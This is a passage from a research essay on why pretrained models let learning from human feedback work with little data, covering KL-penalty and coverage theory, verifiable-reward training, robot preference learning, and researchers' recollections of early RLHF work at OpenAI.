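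For feedback to work, a model needs only to respond appropriately to different requests. These experiments don't establish that it understands instructions as a person does. Base models responded unreliably even at GPT-3's size, and tuning on varied instructions made them more reliable.

### Responses worth comparing

How well a model understands instructions affects the responses labellers can choose between. Suppose only 1% of a model's responses attempt what the user asked. In 98% of random pairs, neither response will attempt the task, and the labeller's choice will mostly reward the less irrelevant one. If half the responses attempt the task, half the pairs will contain exactly one attempt and another quarter will contain two whose quality the labeller can compare, so the same hour of labelling will teach the model far more.

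A prompt or a small set of examples can produce that change before feedback begins, as the distilled prompt did for Anthropic's assistants and the sample responses did for InstructGPT. People comparing responses could then choose among reasonable attempts.

This helps explain why feedback produced general assistants in 2022, but it doesn't mean that models of GPT-2's size couldn't learn from instructions. In 2021, MetaICL tuned a 770-million-parameter GPT-2, almost exactly the size of the 2019 summariser, to pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues had no large instruction collections to prepare their model with, since most date from 2021 or later in Longpre and colleagues' timeline.

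## Theory of why a pretrained model needs less feedback

People can only compare the responses a model writes, so their comparisons reveal little about how to do a task that the model rarely attempts. Several theorists have proved theorems that formalize this idea. The theorems assume simplified versions of training, but they distinguish the human judgments a good starting model saves from the computation it saves.

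### The best policy under a KL penalty

During training, the policy π seeks a high reward r and pays β for each unit of KL divergence from its starting model π₀. For a single prompt, it maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where E is the average over the policy's own outputs y. To find the best policy, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. After substituting this for r(y) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

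J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the result of the update. For example, if r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the best policy writes what the starting model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. Halving β is equivalent to counting the evidence twice.

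Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. With the penalty, two outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio of probabilities. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward.

Real training only approximates π*. With Anthropic's β of 0.001, a one-point lead in reward would multiply an output's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so its assistants must have stopped far short of π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping early at a chosen divergence, and treats the formal result as only suggestive when early stopping is used. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain why reward grew with the square root of the divergence in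 Anthropic's experiments.

### Starting from one in ten or one in a million

Suppose that all outputs are either good or bad, and that good ones score Δ points higher. The odds of a good output are its probability divided by the probability of a bad one, and the best policy multiplies these odds by exp(Δ/β). Raising the probability of a good output from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, from 1/9 to 9, so Δ has to be β · ln 81, or about 4.4β. If the probability starts at one in a million, the odds have to grow by a factor of about 9 million, and Δ has to be about 16β.

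| Good outputs at the start | Reward gap needed to reach 90% | KL divergence at 90% | Average samples to see one good output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2β | 0.4 | 2 |
| 10% | 4.4β | 1.8 | 10 |
| 1% | 6.8β | 3.8 | 100 |
| One in a million | 16.0β | 12.1 | 1 million |

The gap grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. At the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news, 16β is 1.6 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means people choose the good output 83% of the time. A divergence of 12 is also feasible, since OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter summariser reached 18. The penalty alone would therefore not stop feedback from promoting a very rare kind of output.

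Finding a rare good output is the harder part. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers up to 240,000 summaries in 60,000 sets of four. If one summary in a million had been good, labellers would have had about a 21% chance of seeing even one. If one in ten had been good, they would have seen about 24,000. A reward model trained without any good outputs might still score one highly, but the policy has to generate a good output before it can be rewarded for it.

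Real outputs have more than two levels of quality, which makes the search easier. A policy can first learn to write passable outputs, and good ones may then be more common than before. The Atari agents improved this way from random play in several games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Learning a reward from fixed features

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied the separate question of how many comparisons the reward model itself needs. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and output. In practice, the features would be the numbers that a pretrained network computes just before its final layer. The comparisons then only have to determine the d weights.

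Under these assumptions, fitting n comparisons in the usual way leaves an error of about √(d/n) in the learned reward, measured on the kinds of differences that people judged. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The network's parameter count doesn't appear in the formula, because pretraining has already built the features. Böhm and colleagues' reward model, a small network on top of a fixed BERT, was close to this arrangement.

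Training pushes a policy toward the outputs that the reward model scores highest, so a reward model that is accurate on average may still lead to bad outputs. If people have rarely judged an output, it can get a high score by luck, and the policy will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible outputs in which choosing the highest-scoring one yields, on average, at least 0.1 points less true reward than choosing the best one, however many comparisons people make.

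Their remedy is to lower an output's score when the comparisons provide little information about it. The resulting policy then falls short of the best one by at most about

Λ · √(d/n)

Λ measures how badly the comparisons cover the best outputs. It is large when those outputs depend on features that hardly varied within the pairs people judged. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The number of comparisons needed to keep the shortfall fixed therefore grows in proportion to d and to the square of Λ, so a Λ ten times larger requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

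The analysis partly supports OpenAI's choices for InstructGPT. The KL penalty does roughly the same job as lowering uncertain scores, because it keeps the policy near outputs that the data cover. Splitting each ranking into pairs also leads to the right weights with enough data, although fitting the whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently. But Zhu and colleagues analysed only fixed features, while InstructGPT's training could change the features as well as the weights. They also assume that the features can express what people want, which is much of what pretraining has to achieve.

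### Fewer directions to adjust

Researchers have measured a related quantity in networks whose parameters can all change. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned pretrained models while allowing only d numbers to vary:

θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

θ₀ contains the pretrained parameters, θ_d contains the d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers across the whole network. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, for example, the target is 76.5%.

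The table gives the intrinsic dimension for two tasks. The first is deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing (about 3,700 training examples), and the second is deciding whether two questions do (363,000). RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained more thoroughly.

| Model | Matching sentences | Matching questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
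| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of parameters, yet adjusting 207 numbers was enough for the first task. Those numbers take up less than a kilobyte, which fits the earlier calculation of how little information comparisons carry. Both larger models had lower dimensions than the smaller models of the same type, and models from several other families generally followed the same trend. Better pretraining also lowered the dimension at a given size. When the team pretrained RoBERTa-Base again and tested saved copies on six tasks, the dimension fell throughout pretraining.

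If the intrinsic dimension could replace d in the formula of Zhu and colleagues, RoBERTa-Large would need about an eighth as many comparisons as BERT-Base on the first task. No theorem justifies that substitution. The tasks also used labelled answers rather than preferences, and each model's target depended on its own best score. Still, the measurements suggest why a large model might learn from a small dataset despite having more parameters to adjust.

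### When the reward model meets unfamiliar outputs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, calculated how much damage a reward model can do when it is less accurate on the policy's later outputs than on the starting model's. They assume that the reward model has an average squared error of ε on the starting model's outputs and that its scores stay within a fixed range. A policy trained with the KL penalty then falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to

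C · √ε

C is the largest value that π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) can take for any policy π within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. C is small when the starting model already gives reasonable probability to everything the trained policy might write. If C doubles, the squared error has to fall to a quarter for the guarantee to stay the same.

The guarantee explains why a good starting model can work with a less accurate reward model, but it may be far too conservative for real systems because C can be enormous even at a moderate divergence.

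Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the comparisons without a separate reward model, needs a stronger form of coverage. Song and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The starting model writes only the first two, so the comparisons never include the third. A policy can fit the first two almost perfectly and still give the third some probability, which no comparison pushes down. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids this because the policy samples its own responses, and the penalty lowers the reward for any that the starting model would not write.

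The team tested this by adding such a penalty to DPO, using samples from the policy but no new judgments. On Reddit summaries, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 44% to 51%, with GPT-4 as the judge, and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42% to 46%. OpenAI's teams of 2019 to 2022 already sampled from the policy, so they needed only the weaker form of coverage.

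### Paying in judgments or in computing

The idea that a poor starting model needs more feedback is true of the usual methods, but perhaps not of every possible method. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure coverage by

C_cov = max π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

where the maximum is over all prompts x and outputs y. It is roughly the number of samples the starting model has to produce before one is as good as what the best policy writes. In the two-kinds example, if the best policy writes good outputs 90% of the time, C_cov is 9 when the starting model writes them 10% of the time and 900,000 when it writes them one time in a million. A lower number means better coverage.

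Foster and colleagues consider policies that reweight the starting model using d features, and they count judgments separately from samples. A method that has people judge whatever the current policy writes may need about as many judgments as the smaller of C_cov and exp(R/β), where R is the range of possible rewards. The penalty limits how far the best policy can move, which sets the ceiling of exp(R/β), or about 22,000 when R is 1 and β is 0.1. PPO and the version of DPO that collects judgments during training work in this passive way.

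Methods that deliberately look for informative outputs can work with a number of judgments that depends on d and the desired accuracy, however poor the coverage is. But Foster and colleagues prove that these methods can still need a lot of computation when coverage is poor. In the worst case, any such method needs about as many samples as the smaller of C_cov and exp(R/β), provided d is large enough, unless it asks for judgments on a sizeable fraction of all possible outputs. The proof uses a case where a single good output is hidden among many poor ones. A method must either search through an enormous number of possible policies or keep sampling from the starting model until it finds the good output.

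Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses more computation to reduce the number of judgments it needs. It draws many pairs of outputs from the starting model and requests a judgment only if the two differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. Christiano and colleagues had used a simpler version of this idea when they chose clips on which their reward networks' predictions differed.

The method also needs fewer attempts if it can search one token at a time, although this requires a further assumption about the best policy. Suppose a good response requires ten correct decisions in a row, and the starting model gets each right a quarter of the time. The whole response will be right about once in a million attempts. A method that could settle each decision before moving to the next would need about 40 attempts.

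### How predicting text produces coverage

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so it isn't obvious why it should give much probability to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer an explanation based on a more detailed measure. Let π_D be the distribution that the training text comes from and π̂ the pretrained model. For any number N, they define

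Cov_N = P[π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

where y is a response drawn from π_D. This is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than they really are, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when a model writes about N responses and a perfect judge picks the best.

The explanation is that the training loss is logarithmic. If a model gives some kind of text a millionth of its true probability, the loss rises by about 14 every time that text appears, so neglecting even rare text adds substantially to the loss. Chen and colleagues show that the share of text a model neglects shrinks as the training data grow, shrinks further for larger N, and need not grow as responses get longer.

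The theory depends on the assumptions that the model can represent the distribution behind its training data and that this data includes good responses to the task. By this argument, pretraining on text with no summaries would not give a model coverage of good summaries.

A model's average loss can be a poor guide to its coverage. If one response in a thousand is of some unusual kind, a training set of 500 responses may include none of that kind, and the model may give it a probability of zero. The model's KL divergence from the true distribution is then infinite, even though it has neglected only 0.1% of responses. Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that coverage could get worse while the divergence kept improving. Pretraining loss, which Du and colleagues proposed as a better measure than model size, might therefore also fail to predict how well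 a model will respond to feedback.

### A test with checkable answers

Researchers can study the starting model without human labellers by using tasks in mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so careless labelling and shortcuts shared among labellers can't explain a failure.

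The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each one by

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) calls it a basic limitation that training stagnates when the model never samples a correct answer. With groups of 16 answers, a model that is right 10% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 81% of groups. A model that is right one time in a thousand will do so in 1.6% of groups, and one that is right one time in a million will do so in about one group in 60,000. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the shortage of rewards is worst when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model, as the coverage argument predicts.

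Learning from human feedback should fail less abruptly. A learned reward model gives different scores to two bad responses, so the policy still receives some signal when all its responses are bad. Following that signal may or may not lead it towards good responses.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely or also adds new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

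An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves six of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves an average of 5% of the problems and the trained model 54%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves over 99% on average, while the trained model solves only 60%. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

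*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise finds that the training recipes of the time mainly preserved the base model's range of solutions, and says they were unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2. It also describes the opposing view that this pattern appears only in subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can substantially extend reasoning in other subjects.

Pass@k alone can't settle the matter. When answers are short, a model given enough attempts will sometimes guess correctly. A language model also gives almost every text some probability, so the fact that a solution was possible before training means little unless its probability was reasonably high. Raising that probability from one in ten to nine in ten is naturally described as selection, but raising it from one in a million to nine in ten gives the user something that was unavailable in practice,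 even though the formula for π* is the same in both cases.

### Why the theory gives no minimum size

In all these results, success depends on the starting model, but none of the formulas specifies a parameter count at which feedback begins to work. A small model with the right pretraining can have better coverage of a task than a larger model without it.

The theorems also don't explain when a reward model will generalise to new outputs. Zhu and colleagues assume adequate features, Song and colleagues assume a certain accuracy, and Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given. The theorems about learning from comparisons treat people's choices as noisy evidence of what they really want. If labellers consistently prefer copied sentences, as they did in 2019, the best policy under these theorems is one that copies.

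The theory does suggest how steady progress could look like a threshold. Suppose again that people will see 240,000 outputs. If one output in ten million is good, the chance that people see any good output is 2%. At one in a million it is 21%, and at one in a hundred thousand it is 91%. A model that improved steadily would therefore go from almost certain failure to probable success over a fairly narrow range of coverage. With ten times as many outputs, the same rise would begin when good outputs were ten times rarer, so where the threshold appears depends on the amount of feedback as well as on the model.

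## Robots and game agents that start from pretrained models

The argument about coverage applies to any policy, not just language models. If good pretraining explains why feedback worked on text, a robot that starts with useful skills or knowledge should learn from comparisons more easily than the agents of 2017, which started with random behaviour. Since 2021, researchers have tried pretraining the robot's behaviour, then its reward model, then the judge that compares its attempts, and finally the policy itself.

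### Practice without a goal

The simplest kind of pretraining lets the agent practise before anyone judges it. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, gave simulated robots 10,000 steps of practice with no task. During practice, the reward for reaching a state s was

r = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th closest state among those the agent has already visited. The agent therefore earns more by reaching unfamiliar states. It learns nothing about what people want, but the first clips they compare show varied movements rather than random twitching.

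PEBBLE also changed the learning algorithm. The 2017 agents learned only from recent experience, because older experience had been scored by an outdated reward model. PEBBLE keeps all past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well with 1,400 comparisons as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, but even with 2,100 comparisons it performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward. A program that knew the true reward made all these comparisons.

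The team tested the two changes separately on a four-legged robot. Rescoring old experience helped a lot, and adding practice then improved both the speed of learning and the final result. Adding practice to the rebuilt 2017 method also helped on two of the three tasks. The tests of practice changed only the pretraining, so they are good evidence that pretraining helps, but part of PEBBLE's advantage came from better engineering.

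The PEBBLE researchers then gave feedback themselves, using 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. The 2017 team had used 900 to teach repeated backflips, but the two experiments differed in more than pretraining. The PEBBLE team also showed the flip in videos and did not report a success rate.

PEBBLE needed far more feedback for tasks with a robot arm, from 2,500 comparisons for the easier tasks to 50,000 for the hardest, all made by the program. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, later found that practice without a goal gave little benefit on such tasks. They suggest that a walking robot can quickly try out most of the relevant movements, while an arm has to reach a particular object and then handle it. Seeking unfamiliar states rarely produces that sequence, so the agent gets little experience of good behaviour.

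### A reward model trained on other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh left the policy untrained and pretrained the reward model instead. They used comparisons from ten other robot-arm tasks, on the theory that experience with windows and drawers should help a reward model learn about doors. Their method looks for starting parameters ψ that will adapt quickly to a new task. For each earlier task i with comparisons D_i, it makes a trial update, measures the loss L afterwards, and adjusts ψ to lower the total:

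ψ ← ψ − β∇ Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i), D_i)

Here α and β are the step sizes of the trial update and the real one. On a new task, the reward model returns to its pretrained parameters each time new comparisons arrive and adapts again using all the comparisons so far.

This method solved nearly all of six new tasks with between 200 and 2,500 comparisons per task, about a twentieth of PEBBLE's budgets. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons. Neither method used goal-free practice in this test, so the main difference was the pretrained reward model. A version that started from the pretrained parameters but then trained in the usual way performed between the two, which suggests that both the pretraining and the repeated adaptation mattered.

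The saving in labels applies only to the new task. Each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 labelled comparisons each, or 1.5 million in total. A program easily produced these labels from known rewards in simulation, but people could not have supplied that many.

The smaller budgets made human feedback practical. One experienced user taught the arm to close a window with 64 comparisons, while PEBBLE failed completely at this task with the same amount of feedback. The user also found the pairs of clips easier to judge, probably because the pretrained reward model encouraged the arm to touch objects, which made the clips look more different. However, pretraining seems to have hindered learning when the task was to close a door. PEBBLE could make progress by slamming the arm into the door, while the pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first.

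Hejna and Sadigh also tried their policies on a real Franka robot arm, after training them in simulation with comparisons made by a program. In the reaching task, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from an unmarked point on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. In the pushing task, which had two possible targets for a block, the average misses were 19 and 6 centimetres, compared with 28 and 17 for PEBBLE. Pretraining helped in every case, but none of these averages met the researchers' standard for success, which was 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing.

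### A pretrained model as the judge

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about pictures. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used such models in place of human labellers. The model received a description of the goal, such as "to straighten the blue rope", and two images of the agent's attempts. It described each image and compared how close each was to the goal, then chose the better one or reported no clear difference. These choices were used to train a reward model, while the policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward model and the policy both started from random parameters.

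On six of seven simulated tasks, the resulting policies did as well as or better than policies trained on comparisons from the true reward. The exception was folding a cloth, where GPT-4V was a much better judge than Gemini-Pro, which the team used for the other tasks. Both models were more reliable when one image showed much more progress than the other.

Comparisons again worked better than scores. When the team asked the model to rate single images from 0 to 1, it gave 0 to most images from one drawer-opening task, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. An older approach, which measures how closely an image matches a written description, solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*, published in 2025, explains that the accuracy of this matching depends heavily on how similar the robot's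 images are to the model's pretraining data.

A pretrained judge didn't make learning more sample-efficient. Wang and colleagues allowed 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons on every task except cloth folding, where limited access to GPT-4V kept them to 500. The judge made comparisons easier to collect, but the policy still had to discover how to do the task. The team made this easier in the three robot-arm tasks by starting the gripper close to the object. In language models, by contrast, the same kind of pretraining helps both the reward model and the policy.

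Judging real robots is harder. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on recordings of real robots and found that their accuracy varied widely across robots and scenes. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge robots did best overall, ahead of much larger general models, so general pretraining was not enough to make a reliable judge. More accurate judges also produced better policies, in simulation and on real robots, and even small errors in the reward could noticeably affect what a policy learned.

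### Pretrained policies

The closest parallel to RLHF on a language model starts with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model of this type, on 320 demonstrations of a real Franka arm picking up objects, pressing buttons and knocking things over. The arm then attempted 15 tasks five times each, and they kept 30 of the 75 attempts for preference training, apparently the best and worst attempt at each task.

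A formula, not a person, ranked these attempts by whether they succeeded, how much probability the policy assigned to them, and how well they met requirements that GPT-4o had written for each stage of the task. The training method was a version of DPO that compares whole attempts by adding up the change in probability over every step. In the team's comparison, ordinary DPO used preferences about individual steps.

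The table shows success rates over 300 trials per model. Of the 30 test tasks, four were familiar and 26 changed the background, the objects, the action or the wording of the instruction. The figures for those 26 are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and training | Familiar tasks | Changed tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo, demonstrations only | 20% | 3% | 5.7% |
| OpenVLA, demonstrations only | 45% | 30% | 32.3% |
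| OpenVLA, then step-by-step DPO | 50% | 38% | 39.3% |
| OpenVLA, then GRAPE | 67.5% | 48% | 50.3% |

An 18-point gain from 30 attempts is large, and most of the test tasks differed from those in the demonstrations. The starting policy's ability probably made the gain possible. A robot that succeeds 45% of the time has about a 93% chance of at least one success and one failure in five attempts. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is only 5%, and most pairs of attempts would contain two failures.

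When Zhang and colleagues changed the ranking formula to give more weight to avoiding collisions, the collision rate in their real-world safety tests fell from 53% to 30%, and the robot still succeeded more often than before preference training. The pretrained policy could evidently move in several ways, and the rankings influenced which it used.

These results fit the pretrained-prior explanation but don't test it directly. Octo is also a pretrained robot policy, but the team gave it no preference training, so the table can't show whether a better starting policy gains more from the same preferences. A direct test would give the same preference training to policies with different amounts of pretraining.

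Later work also tends to start from policies that already succeed fairly often. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026), simulated robot arms learned each task until they succeeded about 40% of the time, then produced the 500 attempts used for preference training. One of the methods tested still used 1,000 to 5,000 comparisons per task, which a program generated from the true reward. So a few dozen comparisons are not always enough, even when the starting policy is competent.

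### Recent results on real robots

The form of the feedback can matter as much as the starting policy. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a method that learns several separate dimensions of reward and lets a user choose which one the robot pursues. Across four real tasks, including setting a table and folding shorts, the method succeeded 75% of the time. Training on a single overall preference succeeded 33% or 34% of the time, depending on how the researchers matched the amount of feedback, and imitation alone succeeded 31%.

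One of the four tasks favoured the new method because the robot had to put a cube into whichever bowl the user chose. Without that task, the averages are 73% for the new method, 39% for the better of the two single-preference versions and 31% for imitation. An overall preference therefore added little to imitation. A person may prefer an attempt for its speed, its neatness or its result, and a single choice doesn't show which. The experiment compared ways of using feedback, not amounts of pretraining.

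Very few human comparisons can be enough when other data support them. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person made 5 comparisons to teach a real Sawyer arm to lift a banana and 10 to teach it to open a drawer. The method then inferred labels for another 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, respectively. It did better than imitation or training on the human labels alone, though each test had only 10 attempts. The robot also learned from 50 demonstrations per task, half of them successful, so it didn't have to find good behaviour by itself. The experiment varied the use of unlabelled pairs but did not vary pretraining.

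People can also correct a robot by taking control when it is failing. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, from 2026, combines these corrections with preferences. On five real tasks, its method averaged 82.5% success after 63 minutes of training, compared with 58.0% after 81 minutes for an existing method based on corrections. On the hardest task, assembly, it reached 62.5% in about two hours, while the existing method reached 10%. But people were still controlling the robot for about a third of its steps, and the gain came from using their corrections better, so it isn't evidence about what pretraining contributes.

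### Why robots remain harder than text

Robot attempts are slow and expensive, and someone has to put the objects back after each one. Ziegler and colleagues could train GPT-2 on 2 million continuations, while the GRAPE team collected 75 attempts for its real-world preference training. A robot also rarely faces exactly the same scene twice, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that GRAPE's need for paired attempts under the same conditions makes the method infeasible outside controlled settings.

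Robots also have less suitable pretraining data. The web contains billions of examples of people writing, which is what a language model has to do, but very few recordings of the commands that move a robot's joints. Pictures and text can teach a robot what a drawer is without teaching it how hard to pull. GRAPE fine-tuned its models on demonstrations from the robot arm used in its experiments, because most vision-language-action models do poorly in a new setting without this step. Even after fine-tuning, one of the models, Octo, succeeded in only 17 of 300 trials.

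Short clips and single images can leave out important information. Hejna and Sadigh found that the pairs their algorithm rated most informative often looked identical to people, because they differed only slightly in the arm's position. Users could skip such pairs. Among the four people who taught a simple simulated arm, results were worse when fewer than 75% of a person's choices agreed with the true reward.

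Many robot tasks also have stages, and a person can't judge how well a robot places a block until it has learned to pick one up. RL-VLM-F works only if the images show how well the task is going, and its experiments used single images. A photograph of a gripper around a glass doesn't show whether the glass is about to slip. Longer recordings would help, but *RoboReward* leaves long tasks with several stages to future work, because it is harder to estimate progress in them and to tell which earlier action caused a failure. By contrast, a labeller reads a finished summary and has everything needed to judge it on the page.

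## What the researchers involved say, and what their accounts can show

Experiments show how models behave after training, but researchers seldom explain in their papers why they dropped one attempt and started another. Some of the people who made those decisions have since talked about them. They describe an early failure that never led to a paper, and they make the most direct claim that OpenAI's early language models were too weak to learn from feedback.

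### Christiano's history of the work

Paul Christiano led the 2017 experiments and later ran the team behind the 2020 summarisers. His *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defends these projects and gives a short history of them. His critics thought that RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development.

Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He considered a first experiment with computer-generated feedback, to show that a practical amount of feedback was enough. Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that real human feedback would be more persuasive. Christiano calls the result surprisingly successful.

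Christiano turned to language almost at once. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, who later led the GPT-2 work, helped him build a prototype. It used LSTM language models, a recurrent design that came before transformers such as GPT-2. Christiano writes that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

He says nothing else about the prototype, including its task, its size, the number of comparisons or what went wrong. The text may have been so poor that people had nothing good to choose, as the coverage argument would predict. But the training could also have been unstable, or the results merely mediocre. The method did disappoint on a weak language model, but without these details the prototype is only weak evidence for a capability threshold.

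Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more ambitious method by the end of that year. Both took about 2.5 times as long as he had estimated. Counting from mid-2017, that puts the first at roughly the end of 2019, which fits the publication of the GPT-2 experiments that year. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team for this work in 2018. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because the GPT-2 project was going on at the same time, so at least some of the delay came from engineering.

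Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. He describes the 2020 summarisation paper as "polishing the result" until it seemed ready for use in products. His wording suggests steady improvement, and he never says in this history that larger models made a failed method work. But he was summarising several years in a few paragraphs and wasn't trying to explain why the results got better.

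### Amodei on why OpenAI scaled up its models

Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, gives a more dramatic explanation in *Building Anthropic* (2024), a filmed conversation among the company's founders that Anthropic released. He says that RLHF on top of language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

The founders had been reminiscing about GPT-2, GPT-3 and their research on how performance improves with scale. Just before Amodei spoke, Jared Kaplan recalled a common worry that AI would become powerful without understanding human values, or even being able to communicate with people. Language models appealed to the group because they would have to learn much of what people leave unsaid. So by "smart enough" Amodei probably meant something close to the pretrained prior, but he didn't define the phrase. He also didn't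 say which models had been too weak, or how anyone knew they were.

Chris Olah immediately added a second motive for the scaling work. He said the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI did this work because it thought forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and safety seriously. Another founder agreed with him right away. By this account, RLHF can't have been the whole reason for the work.

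Amodei had told the story differently a year earlier. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he said that the group that left to found Anthropic believed, after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, that models would keep getting better with more computing power and that they would also need something besides scale. In this account, scaling and safety research are separate commitments, and he doesn't present either as the reason for the other. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* adds that earlier scaling results partly justified the effort to train GPT-3. These accounts are compatible, since the scaling results could explain why the team expected a larger model to work, and RLHF could explain why some of its members wanted one.

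Christiano's comments under his post fit Amodei's account less well. A commenter found it odd that GPT and RLHF had both begun as alignment strategies, meaning ways to make AI systems do what people intend, yet had so many other uses. Christiano replied that this was false. He had just described RLHF as alignment research, so he must have been rejecting the part about GPT. Another participant pointed out that Google researchers had invented the transformer for ordinary language tasks, and that Radford had introduced GPT-style pretraining at OpenAI with no connection to alignment. Amodei could still be right about the later decision to make the models much larger. But it is safest to treat his remark as evidence of what he and some colleagues wanted from GPT-3, since it is weak evidence of the size at which feedback begins to work.

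### Whether the early work could have waited

People who accept that the models were too weak sometimes conclude that the researchers could have waited a few years and spent the time on methods suited to small models. They argue that human feedback achieved little with the weak models of 2017 to 2019, and that a similar algorithm worked well once strong models existed. Companies would have built strong models anyway, they say, and would then have adopted RLHF because it made the models useful.

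The early record doesn't support the first step as stated. Simulated robots learned from 700 comparisons in 2017, and GPT-2 learned a writing style from 5,000. The later success also depended partly on the earlier work, because the 2020 team changed its labelling and training in response to problems found in 2019. A team starting in 2020 without that work would have had to discover those problems on GPT-3, although it might have done so quickly.

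Amodei's remark seems to support the argument, but it also casts doubt on one step, the claim that researchers could have waited for stronger models. That claim assumes the models would have arrived on schedule without the early experiments. If OpenAI scaled up its models partly because RLHF had disappointed on smaller ones, the strong models might have arrived later.

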